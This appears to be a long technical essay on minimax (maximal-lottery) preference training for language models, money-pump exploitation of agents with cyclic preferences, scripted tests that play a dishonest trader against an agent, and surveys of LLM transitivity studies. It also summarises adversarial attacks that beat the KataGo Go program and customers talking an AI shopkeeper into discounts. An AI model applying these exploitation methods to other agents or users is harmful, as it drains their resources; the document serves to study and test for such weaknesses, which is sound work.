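When a randomly chosen rater compares a response drawn from the minimax winner with one drawn from any rival policy, the probability that the rater prefers the rival's response is at most 50 percent, counting a tie as half. This bound applies to a single comparison and doesn't automatically extend to a series of offers.

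The rival also has to choose its answer before seeing the policy's response. If it could see the response first, it would answer A with C, B with A, and C with B. Against the 40-40-20 mixture it would win 0.4 × 70% + 0.4 × 60% + 0.2 × 70%, or 66 percent of the time. Only the randomness protects the policy, because each individual response is as easy to beat as before.

The guarantee applies only to the preferences used in training. If the preference model's predictions are wrong by up to 5 percentage points on each pair, real raters could prefer a rival up to 55 percent of the time.

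### The case for it as a voting rule

Maura-Rivero and colleagues recommend the minimax winner because it respects majorities. In their example, five people choose a colour. The reward model put red first, but the minimax winner is blue whether or not green is on the list.

The minimax rule also handles near-copies well. Adding an equally good paraphrase of A changed the reward model's top choice, but here A and its paraphrase share A's 40 percent, and B and C keep their 40 and 20 percent. Another advantage is that the mixture doesn't depend on how often each pair appears in the data, as long as there are enough examples of every pair for the preference model to learn the true splits.

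Brandl and colleagues give a more formal argument from two requirements. First, if two groups of people would each accept the same mixture of options, the combined group should accept it too. Second, adding variants of one option shouldn't change the probabilities of the others, and the variants should split their option's probability in the same proportions as if they were the only options. They prove that no deterministic rule meets both requirements, and that the minimax rule is the only random one that does, given some mild technical conditions.

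### Objections

Because the minimax winner respects majorities, it can ignore large minorities. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, consider two responses that split the raters almost evenly. If 51 percent prefer one of them, the minimax winner gives it every time, and the other 49 percent never get the response they prefer. If two raters in a hundred change their minds, the policy switches entirely to the other response. This example contradicts Swamy and colleagues' suggestion that the minimax winner never leaves a significant part of the population consistently unhappy. A policy that simply maximises a reward model's score has the same fault.

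Cycles reduce the problem but don't remove it. Of the ten raters, three like A best, four like B best and three like C best. The minimax winner gives A's supporters more than their share and C's supporters less, because it depends only on which responses beat which.

The alternative is to give each response in proportion to the number of people who like it best, as if a randomly chosen rater decided each time. Kim and colleagues show that pairwise data don't generally determine those numbers, since different populations can produce the same splits. But the data do limit them, and the paper uses these limits to train policies that are roughly proportional. For the ten raters, the limits determine the exact shares. Everyone whose favourite is A must prefer A to C, so they make up at most 30 percent, and the same reasoning gives at most 40 percent for B and 30 percent for C. These add up to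 100 percent, so each group must be at its limit. A policy with those proportions would lose to B 53 percent of the time, which seems a small disadvantage if fair representation matters more than being unbeatable.

Kim and colleagues also list the minimax rule among those that can lower a response's probability when it gains support. In a three-way cycle like the raters', A's probability is the margin of B over C divided by the sum of all three margins. If a rater who ranks B just above A swaps them, the margin of A over B grows. This increases the sum, so A's probability falls.

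Some people will object to the randomness. Brandl and colleagues think it suits decisions that a group makes often, such as where to have lunch, better than one-off decisions with high stakes. They add that the rule randomises only when no option beats all the others. In one set of simulated elections with 15 voters, one option beat all the others 98 percent of the time when there were three options and 59 percent of the time when there were 50. A language model chooses among far more than 50 possible responses, so it will probably need to randomise more often. A user who asks the same question twice may then get different answers.

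## Whether minimax training stops a sequence of bad trades

The minimax guarantee carries over from one comparison to a series of offers if the agent applies the minimax rule to whole plans and keeps to the plan it picks. Such an agent never pays to end up where it started, but one that applies the rule to each offer separately loses money on every circuit. The papers on minimax training discussed above don't cover series of trades, so the arguments and figures below are new derivations from the definition of the minimax winner, except for results credited to particular papers.

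### Solving each offer separately

Suppose the agent holds A, and a trader offers C for A plus 10 cents. The agent can accept or refuse. Brandl, Brandt and Hofbauer (2015), in *Welfare Maximization Entices Participation*, prove that an option is the only best choice exactly when it beats every other option. Unless the two options tie, one beats the other, so the minimax winner is always the majority's choice. Choosing randomly between them would only make the agent easier to beat. If it refused a fifth of the time, a rival that always accepted would win 54 percent of comparisons.

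Assume that 10 cents is too little to change any rater's vote between two different items. The standard pump then works perfectly:

1. Seven of the ten raters prefer C to A, so the agent pays 10 cents for C.
2. Seven prefer B to C, so it pays 10 cents for B.
3. Six prefer A to B, so it pays 10 cents for A.

A majority of the ten raters supports each trade, yet all ten would rather have A and the 30 cents. The agent never uses the 40-40-20 mixture, because no offer includes all three items.

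More consistent choices speed up the losses, as they do at lower temperatures. The minimax agent completes the circuit in three offers, while an agent that copied a randomly chosen rater at each offer would take 4.5 on average.

### Choosing a whole plan at the start

Now suppose the agent knows all three offers in advance and applies the minimax rule once, to complete plans. This matches the formal setup in Swamy and colleagues, where raters compare whole trajectories rather than single steps. Each plan leads to a different outcome:

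| Plan | Outcome | Probability in the minimax winner |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse the first offer | A | 40% |
| Accept only the first | C, 10 cents poorer | 20% |
| Accept the first two | B, 20 cents poorer | 40% |
| Accept all three | A, 30 cents poorer | 0% |

The last plan gets no probability because its outcome is dominated. The proof compares each outcome's average margin against the minimax winner, which I'll call its score:

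1. No outcome can have a score above zero, because nothing beats the minimax winner.
2. The minimax winner ties with itself, so the scores of the outcomes it uses must average zero. Since none is above zero, each of them must be exactly zero.
3. Suppose the minimax winner sometimes ends with A less 30 cents. That outcome's score is then zero.
4. Compare it with A and all the money. Against B and C, the richer version does at least as well. Against the poorer version, the richer one wins, while the poorer one only ties with itself. Against the richer version, the richer one ties and the poorer one loses.
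5. The richer version's score is therefore above zero, which step 1 rules out.

The argument works for any outcome with an available richer version that beats it head to head and does at least as well against everything else. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves a related theorem about choosing among language models. The theorem holds across a range of possible preference data, but it requires the better option to do strictly better than the worse one against every rival. That condition isn't met here, since A beats B by 6 to 4 with or without the 30 cents.

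Khalaf and colleagues also prove that adding inferior variants of an option doesn't change the probabilities of the other options. So a trader can't raise the plan's probability of B or C by adding more ways to end up with A and less money.

The proof assumes that raters can see the agent's balance. If the transcripts they compare don't show it, A and A less 30 cents look identical and tie, and the minimax winner can divide A's 40 percent probability between them in any way. Small errors in the raters' judgments matter less. For example, if raters notice the missing money but prefer A less 30 cents to B by 65 to 35 instead of 60 to 40, the poorer version still gets no probability, because it loses so badly to A.

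The agent still pays 10 cents on average, and 40 percent of the time it ends up with B and 20 cents less. This outcome isn't dominated, because no available plan leads to B for less. In the upfront pump, where the trader asks for 10 cents to leave the agent alone, the agent pays nothing. It can get A, B or C for free there, so it picks them with probabilities of 40, 40 and 20 percent, respectively.

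### Planning and then reconsidering

The agent can carry out the mixed plan one step at a time. In the standard pump, it accepts the first offer with 60 percent probability and the second with 67 percent, and it never accepts the third. But suppose it solves the problem again at each offer, using only the outcomes it can still reach.

At the first offer nothing has changed, so the agent accepts 60 percent of the time. At the second offer, it can no longer end up with A and all its money. The remaining outcomes are C less 10 cents, B less 20 cents and A less 30 cents. None of them dominates A less 30 cents, so the probability of that outcome rises from zero to 40 percent, and the agent accepts the second offer 80 percent of the time. At the third offer, it chooses between B and A. The majority prefers A, so it accepts every time, although the original plan was never to accept this offer.

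The agent completes the circuit with probability 0.6 × 0.8, or 48 percent. It calculated correctly at every step, but it lost the protection because it kept no record that A had once been free.

The table compares this agent with the others. One of them has foresight, meaning that it applies the majority's choice at each offer while predicting its own later choices.

| How the agent decides | Standard pump, 10 cents per swap | Upfront pump |
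|---|---|---|
| Solves each offer alone | Loses 30 cents every time | Pays nothing, ends with C |
| Makes a plan and keeps to it | Never completes the circuit, spends 10 cents on average | Pays nothing, ends with A, B or C |
| Makes a plan but re-solves at each offer | Loses 30 cents 48% of the time | Pays nothing, ends with B or C |
| Predicts its own later choices | Pays 10 cents once, for C | Pays 10 cents to keep A |

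Only resolute choice avoids paying for the original item in both pumps. The minimax objective doesn't give an agent resolute choice or foresight. It specifies which distribution over outputs is best, and the developer decides whether an output is a single answer or a whole series of trades.

Training aims at the first agent in the table if raters compare answers turn by turn, and at the second if they compare complete trading sessions. Training on complete sessions can work without any deliberate commitment by the agent, because the trained agent may refuse the third offer out of habit. But an agent that reasons about each decision from scratch could still decide to accept it.

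The agent also needs the right information to follow this habit. In Swamy and colleagues' setup, a policy chooses based only on the current state. Suppose that state is only "You hold B, will you pay 10 cents for A?" An agent that began with A should refuse, while an agent that began with B and faces only this offer should accept, because six of the ten raters prefer A. If the state doesn't include the starting point or the earlier trades, the policy has to treat both situations the same way.

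### Fishburn's reply to the money pump

Peter Fishburn, one of the originators of the minimax rule in voting, also developed a theory of utility that allows cyclic preferences. Standard expected utility gives every option a score. Fishburn's theory instead gives a number φ(p, q) to every pair of lotteries, which is positive if the agent prefers p to q. As Brandl, Brandt and Hofbauer set it out, the function has to satisfy two conditions:

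φ(p, q) = −φ(q, p)

φ(λp + (1 − λ)q, r) = λφ(p, r) + (1 − λ)φ(q, r)

Reversing the comparison reverses the sign of φ, and the value of a mixture is the weighted average of the values of its parts. Standard utility is the special case in which φ(p, q) is the difference between the scores of p and q. By the minimax theorem, cyclic preferences of this kind still have a best mixture. For the ten raters, φ can be the margin, and the best mixture is the 40-40-20 minimax winner.

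Brandl and Brandt (2017), in *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences*, report Fishburn's reply that the money pump "applies transitive thinking", in the form of money, to preferences that are not transitive. This is a fair point about rationality, but an owner whose agent is money-pumped still loses money.

Brandl and Brandt's more practical objection is that the money pump works by splitting one choice into three. If the agent could choose freely among A, B, C and all their mixtures, it would take its favourite mixture and have no reason to exchange it later.

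This reply covers an agent that chooses once from all the mixtures and then keeps its choice. That is realistic for divisible goods. In one of Brandl and Brandt's examples, 100 delegates have cyclic majority preferences over four budget proposals. The best mixture is one sixth of the first proposal, one sixth of the second and two thirds of the third. This mixture is itself a budget that a government could adopt.

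If A, B and C can't be divided, the mixture is a lottery ticket. Once the draw gives the agent A, a trader can offer it C for 10 cents, and the pump can start. Even before the draw, the agent has to refuse swaps between things it values equally. The ticket ties with A, so an agent that sometimes accepts such swaps for free might exchange the ticket for A and be back in the cycle. The tie also gives an agent that starts with A no reason to pay for the ticket.

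Fishburn's theory also shows that uncertain trades can create cycles when the raters agree completely. Suppose everyone prefers gold to silver, silver to bronze, and bronze to nothing. The agent compares gambles by how often each gives the better prize:

- A 60 percent chance of gold, otherwise nothing, beats a certain silver by 60 to 40.
- A certain silver beats a 40 percent chance of gold, otherwise bronze, by 60 to 40.
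- A 40 percent chance of gold, otherwise bronze, beats a 60 percent chance of gold, otherwise nothing, by 40 to 36, with 24 percent ties.

Brandl and Brandt call this kind of cycle the Steinhaus-Trybula paradox. A trader could find an agent that holds the 60 percent chance of gold, swap it for the second gamble for free, then charge the agent 10 cents to switch to silver and another 10 cents to return to the original gamble. (The first swap has to be free because a charge would turn the ties into losses.) Checking that raters agree about A, B and C is therefore not enough if the agent trades gambles and solves each offer separately.

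### Repeated choices that approach the minimax winner

In *A Natural Adaptive Process for Collective Decision-Making* (Brandl and Brandt, 2021), a long series of choices between two options does lead to the minimax winner. The process uses an urn full of balls, each labelled with an option:

1. A randomly chosen voter draws two balls and says which option they prefer.
2. That option wins the round, and the voter relabels the losing ball to match it.
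3. Both balls go back into the urn.
4. Occasionally, instead of a vote, a random ball gets a random label.

Brandl and Brandt prove that with enough balls and rare enough random relabelling, the proportions of winners approach a mixture close to the minimax winner. They simulated a symmetric three-way cycle among 900 voters, with 5,000 balls and 500,000 rounds. All the balls began with the same label, but the urn moved towards equal thirds of each label and stayed nearby most of the time. With the ten raters, the urn would settle near 40-40-20.

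This doesn't contradict the first case, where separate two-option choices led round the cycle. The urn's pairs are drawn at random, whereas a trader picks pairs that keep the pump going. The urn's contents also carry information from one round to the next, while an agent that solves each offer separately carries over only its current holding. The size of the majority affects the urn's result because a single random voter decides each round. If a majority vote decided each pair instead, the ten raters' urn would settle near equal thirds.

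Even then, the group would keep paying after the proportions settled. Suppose the urn is at 40-40-20 and each relabelling after a vote costs 10 cents. Two randomly drawn balls have different labels 64 percent of the time, so the group pays 6.4 cents per round on average, indefinitely. The proportions stay about the same because the flows balance. In every 100 rounds, about six more balls change from A to C than from C to A, and the net flows from C to B and from B to A are the same size, so the labels keep moving around the money pump's cycle.

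The occasional random labels keep bringing bad options back into the urn; without them, all options but one would eventually disappear. Brandl and Brandt warn that over any finite number of rounds, the process might choose poor options a significant part of the time, including ones that every voter likes less than some alternative. They show that the probability of straying far from the long-run result falls exponentially as the number of rounds grows.

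### Approximate solutions

The proof that a whole-plan agent never completes the circuit assumes an exact minimax winner, but training produces only an approximate one. For example, a policy could end the standard pump with A 27.5 percent of the time, B 27.5 percent, C 32.5 percent, and A less 30 cents 12.5 percent. No rival beats this policy more than 52.5 percent of the time, so it is nearly a minimax winner, yet it completes the pump and loses 30 cents in one session out of eight.

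For the ten raters, 12.5 percent is the worst possible result at that level of accuracy, and it shrinks in proportion to the error. To bring it below 1 percent, training must ensure that no rival wins more than 50.2 percent of the time. With four plans, Swamy and colleagues' bound for a standard update rule guarantees the first level of accuracy after about 9,000 rounds and the second after about 1.4 million. The bound is a worst case, so real training may need far fewer rounds. However, a win rate near 50 percent does not by itself show that an agent is safe from money pumps.

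The penalty for moving away from the starting model adds another source of error. If the starting model chooses the four plans equally often and β is 0.1, the ideal penalised policy still completes the circuit about 5 percent of the time. More training won't fix this, because the target policy includes the bad plan. The rate would be higher if the starting model tended to accept offers.

Longer negotiations are harder to cover because twenty yes-or-no offers allow about a million plans. The bound grows slowly with the number of plans, so in theory a million plans need only ten times as many rounds as four. But Swamy and colleagues' main theorem assumes that every round reveals how well every plan would have done. They extend the argument to the more realistic case where the learner sees only the comparisons it samples. A developer can sample only a tiny fraction of a million plans, so the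 agent's response to the rest depends on how well it generalises.

### What happened to self-play Go programs

Go programs are the best-known example of self-play failing against unfamiliar opponents. Go is a zero-sum game, and the programs learn by playing against themselves, so in principle training should push them towards a strategy that no opponent can exploit. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) described an attack that beat KataGo, the strongest open-source program, which was already far better than any human.

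The researchers trained an adversary against a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary won 97 percent of its games against a 2022 version, although it was so weak at ordinary Go that amateurs could beat it. It won mainly by getting KataGo to form a ring of stones around a small enemy group. KataGo did not detect that the whole ring was in danger until it was too late to save it. The attack is called "cyclic" because of the ring and has nothing to do with preference cycles. One of the researchers learned to use the attack without computer help and beat several other superhuman programs with it.

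Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested three defences. KataGo's developer had added examples of the attack to its training games. The researchers ran nine rounds of training in which an attacker and a defender took turns to improve. They also replaced KataGo's usual neural network with a different type, a vision transformer. Each defence faced newly trained attackers, with the results below. "Visits" measure how much the program searches before each move, and KataGo is superhuman from about 64 visits.

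| Defended program | Attack | Visits | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Inducing it to give away stones | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | Cyclic, continued from earlier rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds | Cyclic, trained separately | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds | Cyclic, trained separately | 4,096 | 4% |
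| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences helped the programs beat attacks they had trained against, and the 4 percent in the table shows that more search could defeat some new ones. But the attackers kept finding variations that humans could easily answer, often with a small fraction of the computing power used to train the defender. Since changing the network didn't remove the weakness, Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely cause. A program that only plays copies of itself may never see the positions that would reveal its mistakes.

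There is no good reason to think the problem has gone away. KataGo switched its self-play training to stronger transformer networks in August 2026. But its published ratings come from games between KataGo networks, which might not reveal such a weakness, and a transformer was vulnerable in 2024. The former world champion Ke Jie also said in August 2026 that people can beat the best programs by playing like a confused beginner, even after giving the program a nine-stone head start, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026). He said this on a livestream, and it wasn't a controlled test.

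A more famous human victory is weaker evidence. In July 2026, the top-ranked player Shin Jin-seo beat KataGo two games to one (강, 2026, *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*). But Shin had a two-stone head start and five hours per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move (羊城晚报, 2026, *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！*). In the second game, Shin won by protecting his early lead and playing the endgame precisely, not with a trick like the cyclic attack.

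Trading agents could be easier or harder to exploit than Go programs. A three-offer pump has far fewer possible moves than a game of Go, so developers could cover it much more thoroughly in training. But a Go program trains against an opponent that is trying to beat it. In minimax training for language models, the opponent is a rival policy that answers the same prompt, not a trader who chooses the next prompt. The agent may therefore not face a hostile trader until after deployment, unless developers include such traders in training.

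## Testing a trained agent for cycles and losses

Tseng and colleagues found weaknesses in finished Go programs by training attackers against them. Testing a trading agent should take less work, because the developer can play the dishonest trader with a short script. The developer first asks the agent questions to check its choices for a preference cycle, then offers it trades for a fee to see whether anyone could profit from the cycle.

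### Looking for a cycle

The tester first fixes the agent's role, since the same model may choose differently as an office buyer and as a personal shopper. The agent gets the same instructions, tools and sampling settings it will have when deployed. The tester then picks about twelve options from the things the deployed agent will trade, including some that are each best in a different respect.

Twelve options make 66 pairs. Testing each pair in both orders and four wordings, with ten repeats of each combination of order and wording, gives 80 answers per pair and takes 5,280 questions, each asked in a new session.

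Chawla and colleagues used a similar design, with random labels, but discarded answers that didn't name an option. A developer should count those answers, because refusing to choose is a safe response to a trader. Refusals may also be common. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Llama 3.1 70B put about a quarter of its probability on something other than the listed options.

Asking about each pair in both orders matters because position bias can hide a cycle as well as create one. A model that always picks the first option will seem to have a perfectly consistent ranking if the tester always lists the options alphabetically.

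The next step is to work out how much inconsistency a single noisy ranking would produce. Chawla and colleagues did this as follows:

1. Calculate each option's average win rate.
2. Fit a curve that predicts how often one option beats another from the gap between their averages. The curve can have any shape as long as it never falls as the gap grows.
3. Use the curve to simulate 1,000 sets of answers, with the same number of answers per pair as in the real data.
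4. Check whether the real answers are more inconsistent than the simulated ones.

Their measure of inconsistency can be large without a preference cycle, so a better measure here is the largest cycle sum among the triples whose majority choices form a cycle. The restriction is necessary because language models often give the same answer every time. Suppose an agent is asked about each pair 80 times and always picks A over B, B over C and A over C. With the usual half-answer added to each side, every preference strength is ln(80.5/0.5), or 5.08, and the cycle sum is 5.08 + 5.08 − 5.08 = 5.08. That is more than twice the ten raters' 2.10, even though the agent's choices contain no cycle.

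Searching many triples also turns up large cycle sums by chance. Twelve options contain 220 triples, and an agent that tossed a coin for every answer would typically have a largest cycle sum of roughly 1.1. The tester should therefore ask again about the triple with the largest sum and judge it only by the new answers. With 200 new answers per pair and the ten raters' splits, the standard error of the cycle sum is about 0.26, so a sum of 2.10 would be about eight standard errors above zero.

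Pooling the wordings can mislead too. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, give an example that we can apply to two wordings of the same questions:

| | A over B | B over C | A over C | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First wording | 90% | 60% | 90% | A-B-C |
| Second wording | 20% | 90% | 0% | B-C-A |
| Average | 55% | 75% | 45% | Cycle |

The agent's choices form a cycle when averaged over the two wordings, but not under either wording alone. A psychologist might call this cycle an artefact, but a trader could still exploit it, and could do much better than at the average rates by choosing the wording for each offer. Under the second wording, the agent trades A for C every time and C for B 90 percent of the time. Under the first, it trades B for A 90 percent of the time. A security test should therefore also look for the worst combination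 of wordings.

### Making paid offers

Answers to questions don't reliably predict what a model will do with money. Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions in Large Language Models*, found that on a betting market, models often did not even bet in the direction of their own beliefs. This held even for models that were accurate or well calibrated. So the tester has to run the trades:

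1. Give the agent A and a budget of, say, $100, in the same environment it will use when deployed.
2. In separate sessions, offer each swap in the cycle for one cent, and keep doubling the price until the agent refuses. Repeat this to find a price that it usually accepts.
3. Run the whole circuit at those prices. Stop when the agent has refused the same offer several times, run out of money or received 100 offers.
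4. Run the upfront pump as well, announcing the later offers and charging the agent to be left alone.
5. Record what the agent holds and how much money it has after every offer.

The main result is how much money the agent has lost by the time it holds A again. Not every payment is a loss, because an agent that pays 10 cents for something it prefers and then stops has bought it.

If the agent never completes the circuit in 50 independent runs, the true completion rate could still be as high as about 6 percent (at 95 percent confidence). Lowering that limit to 1 percent takes about 300 runs with no completed circuit.

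### Checking that the cycle is to blame

An agent can lose money in this test for reasons unrelated to its preferences. In a 2025 trial called Project Vend, for example, Anthropic had its Claude model run a small office shop. Customers talked the model into giving discounts, and it sold some goods at a loss.

The most important control repeats the offers, at the same prices, with three options that form no cycle. The agent's preferences among them should be about as strong as those among the cyclic options. If the agent prefers A to B by 6 to 4, B to C by 7 to 3 and C to A by 7 to 3, a good control would have the same splits with the last preference reversed, so that the agent prefers A to C.

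Under the earlier pricing assumption of a dollar per unit of log-odds and 10 cents per swap, the agent with the cycle loses 30 cents every 4.7 offers on average. The agent with the control preferences accepts C for A only 28 percent of the time, but it still eventually completes the circuit, losing 30 cents every 6.8 offers on average. About two thirds of the first agent's losses would therefore have happened without the cycle, but a tester who ran only the cyclic options would have attributed all of them to it.

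| Condition | Likely cause of a loss |
|---|---|
| Cyclic options, new session for each offer | The cycle, or random acceptance |
| Cyclic options, one continuous session | The same, in an agent that doesn't use its memory of earlier trades |
| Options with a clear ranking | Random acceptance |
| An item offered in exchange for an identical one, at a price | Agreeing to whatever the trader proposes |
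| Cyclic options with a sales pitch | Persuasion, if the loss is larger than with neutral wording |

If comparing the first two rows shows that the agent loses money only when each offer comes in a new session, the owner may be able to protect it just by giving it a record of its past trades.

Offering an agent two identical items is a useful test for biases unrelated to the items' value. When *The Innate Economic Preferences* offered twelve models two identical portfolios, nine scored below 0.1 on a scale where 1 means choosing each equally often. Their choices depended on the portfolios' labels or positions. This does no harm when the portfolios are free and identical, but it could make an agent accept a worthless swap because "accept" is listed first. A tester can control for this by putting "refuse" first in half of the offers.

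A persuasive trader can also change the agent's preferences. Adding a third portfolio that was worse than the other two shifted the odds between those two in every model, most of all in Gemma 4 31B. Emotional language can shift choices too. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) found that a small reasoning model, Qwen3-4B, stopped gambling altogether when the prompt told it to feel afraid. A pitch that changes the agent's preferences partway through the trades can cost it money even if those preferences were not cyclic at any one moment.

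### Measuring losses from purchase records

Once an agent is in use, its owner can check its purchases for inconsistency without running an experiment. Economists do this with the money pump index, which Echenique, Lee and Shum introduced in *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations* (2011). It estimates how much a trader could have taken from a buyer, as a share of what the buyer spent.

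Suppose an agent buys two goods in two different weeks:

| | Price of X | Price of Y | Basket bought | Cost | Cost of the other week's basket |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | $2 | $1 | 4 X and 1 Y | $9 | $6 |
| Week 2 | $1 | $2 | 1 X and 4 Y | $9 | $6 |

In week 1 the agent could have bought the second basket for $3 less, so its choice suggests it preferred the first. In week 2 it could have bought the first basket for $3 less, which suggests the opposite. A trader who knew this in advance could buy each basket in the week when it cost $6 and sell it to the agent for $9 in the other week. The trader would make $6 on sales of $18, so the index is 6/18, or 33 percent.

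For two purchases, the formula is

index = [p₁·(x₁ − x₂) + p₂·(x₂ − x₁)] / (p₁·x₁ + p₂·x₂)

where x₁ and x₂ are the baskets, p₁ and p₂ are the prices each week, and p·x is the cost of a basket at those prices. Longer cycles work the same way, with one saving for each purchase in the cycle.

Echenique and colleagues applied the index to households' food purchases and found many violations, most of them small. A count of violations alone would not have shown how small they were. Losses in a trading test can likewise be measured against the value of the goods traded. For example, if an agent loses 30 cents on swaps among items worth $10 each, and $30 of goods change hands, it has lost 1 percent of the value traded.

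The index measures how much a trader could have taken, which may be far more than anyone took. It also assumes the buyer's preferences are fixed, so an agent whose owner needed more X in week 1 and more Y in week 2 would look exploitable when it was only following instructions.

### Results for language models

Researchers have mostly run only the first half of this test, asking models to choose between two options at a time without selling them anything. The results range from almost no cycles to cycles in two fifths of the sets tested.

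Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025) report some of the most favourable results in *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom*. They tested ten versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 on five sets of five gambles, including Tversky's. They asked about every pair in both orders, in six formats and with ten random seeds, for a total of 60,000 choices. They then checked the choices for two kinds of consistency. The first requires a model's majority choices to fit one ranking. The second allows the model to switch among several rankings, as long as each is consistent.

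Of 600 statistical comparisons, 11 gave substantial evidence of a violation. Seven came from Llama 3 8B Instruct, and all 11 came from versions that Meta had fine-tuned for chat or following instructions. Six appeared when the prompt gave prizes with a dollar sign and chances as percentages. Only one of the 11 was evidence against a single majority ranking, so the comparisons showed very little sign of actual preference cycles.

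The test was fairly easy to pass, though. Song and colleagues pooled the results from the two presentation orders, so a model that always picked the first gamble would choose each gamble in a pair 10 times out of 20. That pattern satisfies both kinds of consistency, even though the model has no preferences among the gambles.

*The Innate Economic Preferences* tested twelve newer models on portfolios that differed in expected return and risk, and combined the two presentation orders to remove the effect of position. It then looked at triples in which the first two choices implied the third. For eleven models, the third choice agreed in 95.7 to 100 percent of those triples. For Claude 4.5 Haiku, it agreed in 85.7 percent. Random choices would agree in 50 percent, so Haiku was still mostly consistent, but one in seven of its testable triples was a cycle.

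None of the seven models Chawla and colleagues tested fitted a single noisy ranking, but the size of the misfit varied widely. They measured how far a model's preference for the best of three options over the worst fell short of what a single ranking requires. The average shortfall beyond what noise would explain ranged from 0.02 percentage points for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations to 9.2 points for OLMo 3 7B on moral dilemmas.

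The inconsistency was also concentrated in particular items. DeepSeek-R1 14B behaved as if Denver were the third-largest city in the set in some answers and the forty-first in others. Triples that included Denver broke the consistency rule 13.8 percent of the time, compared with 5.7 percent overall. A small random sample of triples could easily miss such an item, which is a good reason to ask about every pair.

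Wasson and colleagues tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2, Grok 4.1 Fast and Llama 4 Maverick. Each model chose which of two acts was morally worse, such as hurting an animal or betraying a group. The acts came in six sets, ranging from most to least severe, and each set had one act for each of seven moral principles. The researchers tested both orders separately, giving 60 sets of choices across the five models. They read the probabilities of the two answers directly from the model, so the results contain no sampling noise.

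In 36 of the 60 cases, a single ranking matched the model's more probable choice on all 21 pairs. The other 24 each contained at least one preference cycle (unless there were exact ties). Only 8 cases had a ranking that the model followed with at least 90 percent probability on every pair. GPT-5.2 did best, with a consistent ranking in 10 of its 12 cases.

### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from different definitions of failure. *The Innate Economic Preferences* scored one triple at a time, while Wasson and colleagues failed a whole set if any of its 35 triples contained a cycle. If cycles occurred independently in just 1.5 percent of triples, about 60 percent of sets would pass, the share Wasson and colleagues found. Cycles tend to cluster, so the true rate per triple is probably higher. Still, an agent that passes 60 percent of sets may pass well over 90 percent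 of triples. That pass rate for sets is also far better than chance, since only 0.24 percent of possible choice patterns among seven options have no cycles.

The studies also test different kinds of consistency. The ten raters' splits form a preference cycle even though they come from a mixture of consistent rankings. An agent that always chooses A over B and B over C, but chooses A over C only half the time, has no preference cycle, but no mixture of rankings could explain its choices. This is why 10 of the 11 violations in Song and colleagues' study are not evidence of cycles. Wasson and colleagues found that only 13 of their 60 cases fitted a mixture of rankings, but this is weak evidence of how many could be money-pumped.

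Averaging makes models look more consistent. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's answers over all six sets and both orders, four of the five models passed both tests. Gemini's answers did not fit a mixture of rankings in any of its 12 cases, but their average did. An average of mixtures is always another mixture, so averaging can turn a failure into a pass on that test but never the reverse. On the single-ranking test, averaging can do either, as in the example with two wordings.

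Test results also depend on the kind of options the agent compares. A model can compare any pair of portfolios by weighing two numbers with the same formula, but no formula that simple settles whether cruelty to a pet is worse than cheating in a race. A developer therefore can't use a good score on gambles as evidence about an agent that will choose among flats, job applicants or holiday plans.

Letting a model reason before it answers seems to make its choices more rational. Tak and colleagues tested several families of models on four standard conditions for rational choice, including transitivity, and the models met these conditions more often when they generated reasoning first. The other studies can't confirm this for cycles, because Song and colleagues, Wasson and colleagues and *The Innate Economic Preferences* all used answers that models gave without reasoning first.

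Chawla and colleagues did test reasoning models. One of them, DeepSeek-R1 14B, is built on Qwen 2.5 14B, and they also tested a version of Qwen 2.5 14B that doesn't reason first. The reasoning model was more consistent on jokes, cities and isotopes, but on moral dilemmas its average shortfall was about twice as large (7.8 percentage points against 3.9). Reasoning may not be the cause, since the two models also differ in other training, but the result shows that reasoning doesn't guarantee consistency.

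### Must a next-word predictor have cycles?

Goldstein argues in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational* that more training will not remove preference cycles from language models. An ideal agent chooses the action with the highest expected value, whereas a language model produces the words most likely to come next. Goldstein thinks this difference guarantees the cycles.

Suppose a model is unsure which ranking of three actions its answer should reflect. It gives A-B-C a probability of 40 percent, and B-C-A, C-A-B and C-B-A 20 percent each. When asked to choose between A and B, it gives A 60 percent, because the rankings that put A above B have a total probability of 60 percent. For the same reason, it gives B 60 percent against C, and C 60 percent against A. If it always outputs the likelier answer, it has a preference cycle. This is the ten-rater problem with one model's uncertainty in place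 of disagreement between people.

The argument assumes that the model's answers to different questions all reflect the same probabilities over rankings, which Goldstein calls semantic coherence. It also assumes that the model stays uncertain about the ranking. Goldstein expects any model trained to predict text to do so, because spreading probability over several continuations is the most accurate way to predict what people will write.

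But uncertainty over rankings doesn't always produce a cycle. If A, B and C have weights of 3, 2 and 1 in the Luce model described earlier, all six rankings are possible. A still beats B 60 percent of the time, B beats C 67 percent and A beats C 75 percent, so a model that outputs the likelier answer has no cycle. Goldstein's conclusion holds only if the likelier answers form a cycle, and among three options they usually don't. In the results discussed earlier, only 6 to 9 percent of random groups of rankings had a cyclic majority.

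The evidence from portfolios supports the same conclusion. Four of the twelve models in *The Innate Economic Preferences* had no cycles in any testable triple. The study scored them by which option was more probable, which is the case Goldstein describes. The argument is more plausible as a claim that every model has a cycle somewhere. Liu and colleagues' theorem implies that a cyclic majority is almost certain when there are enough options and the rankings are varied enough, but the trader would still have to find the cycle.

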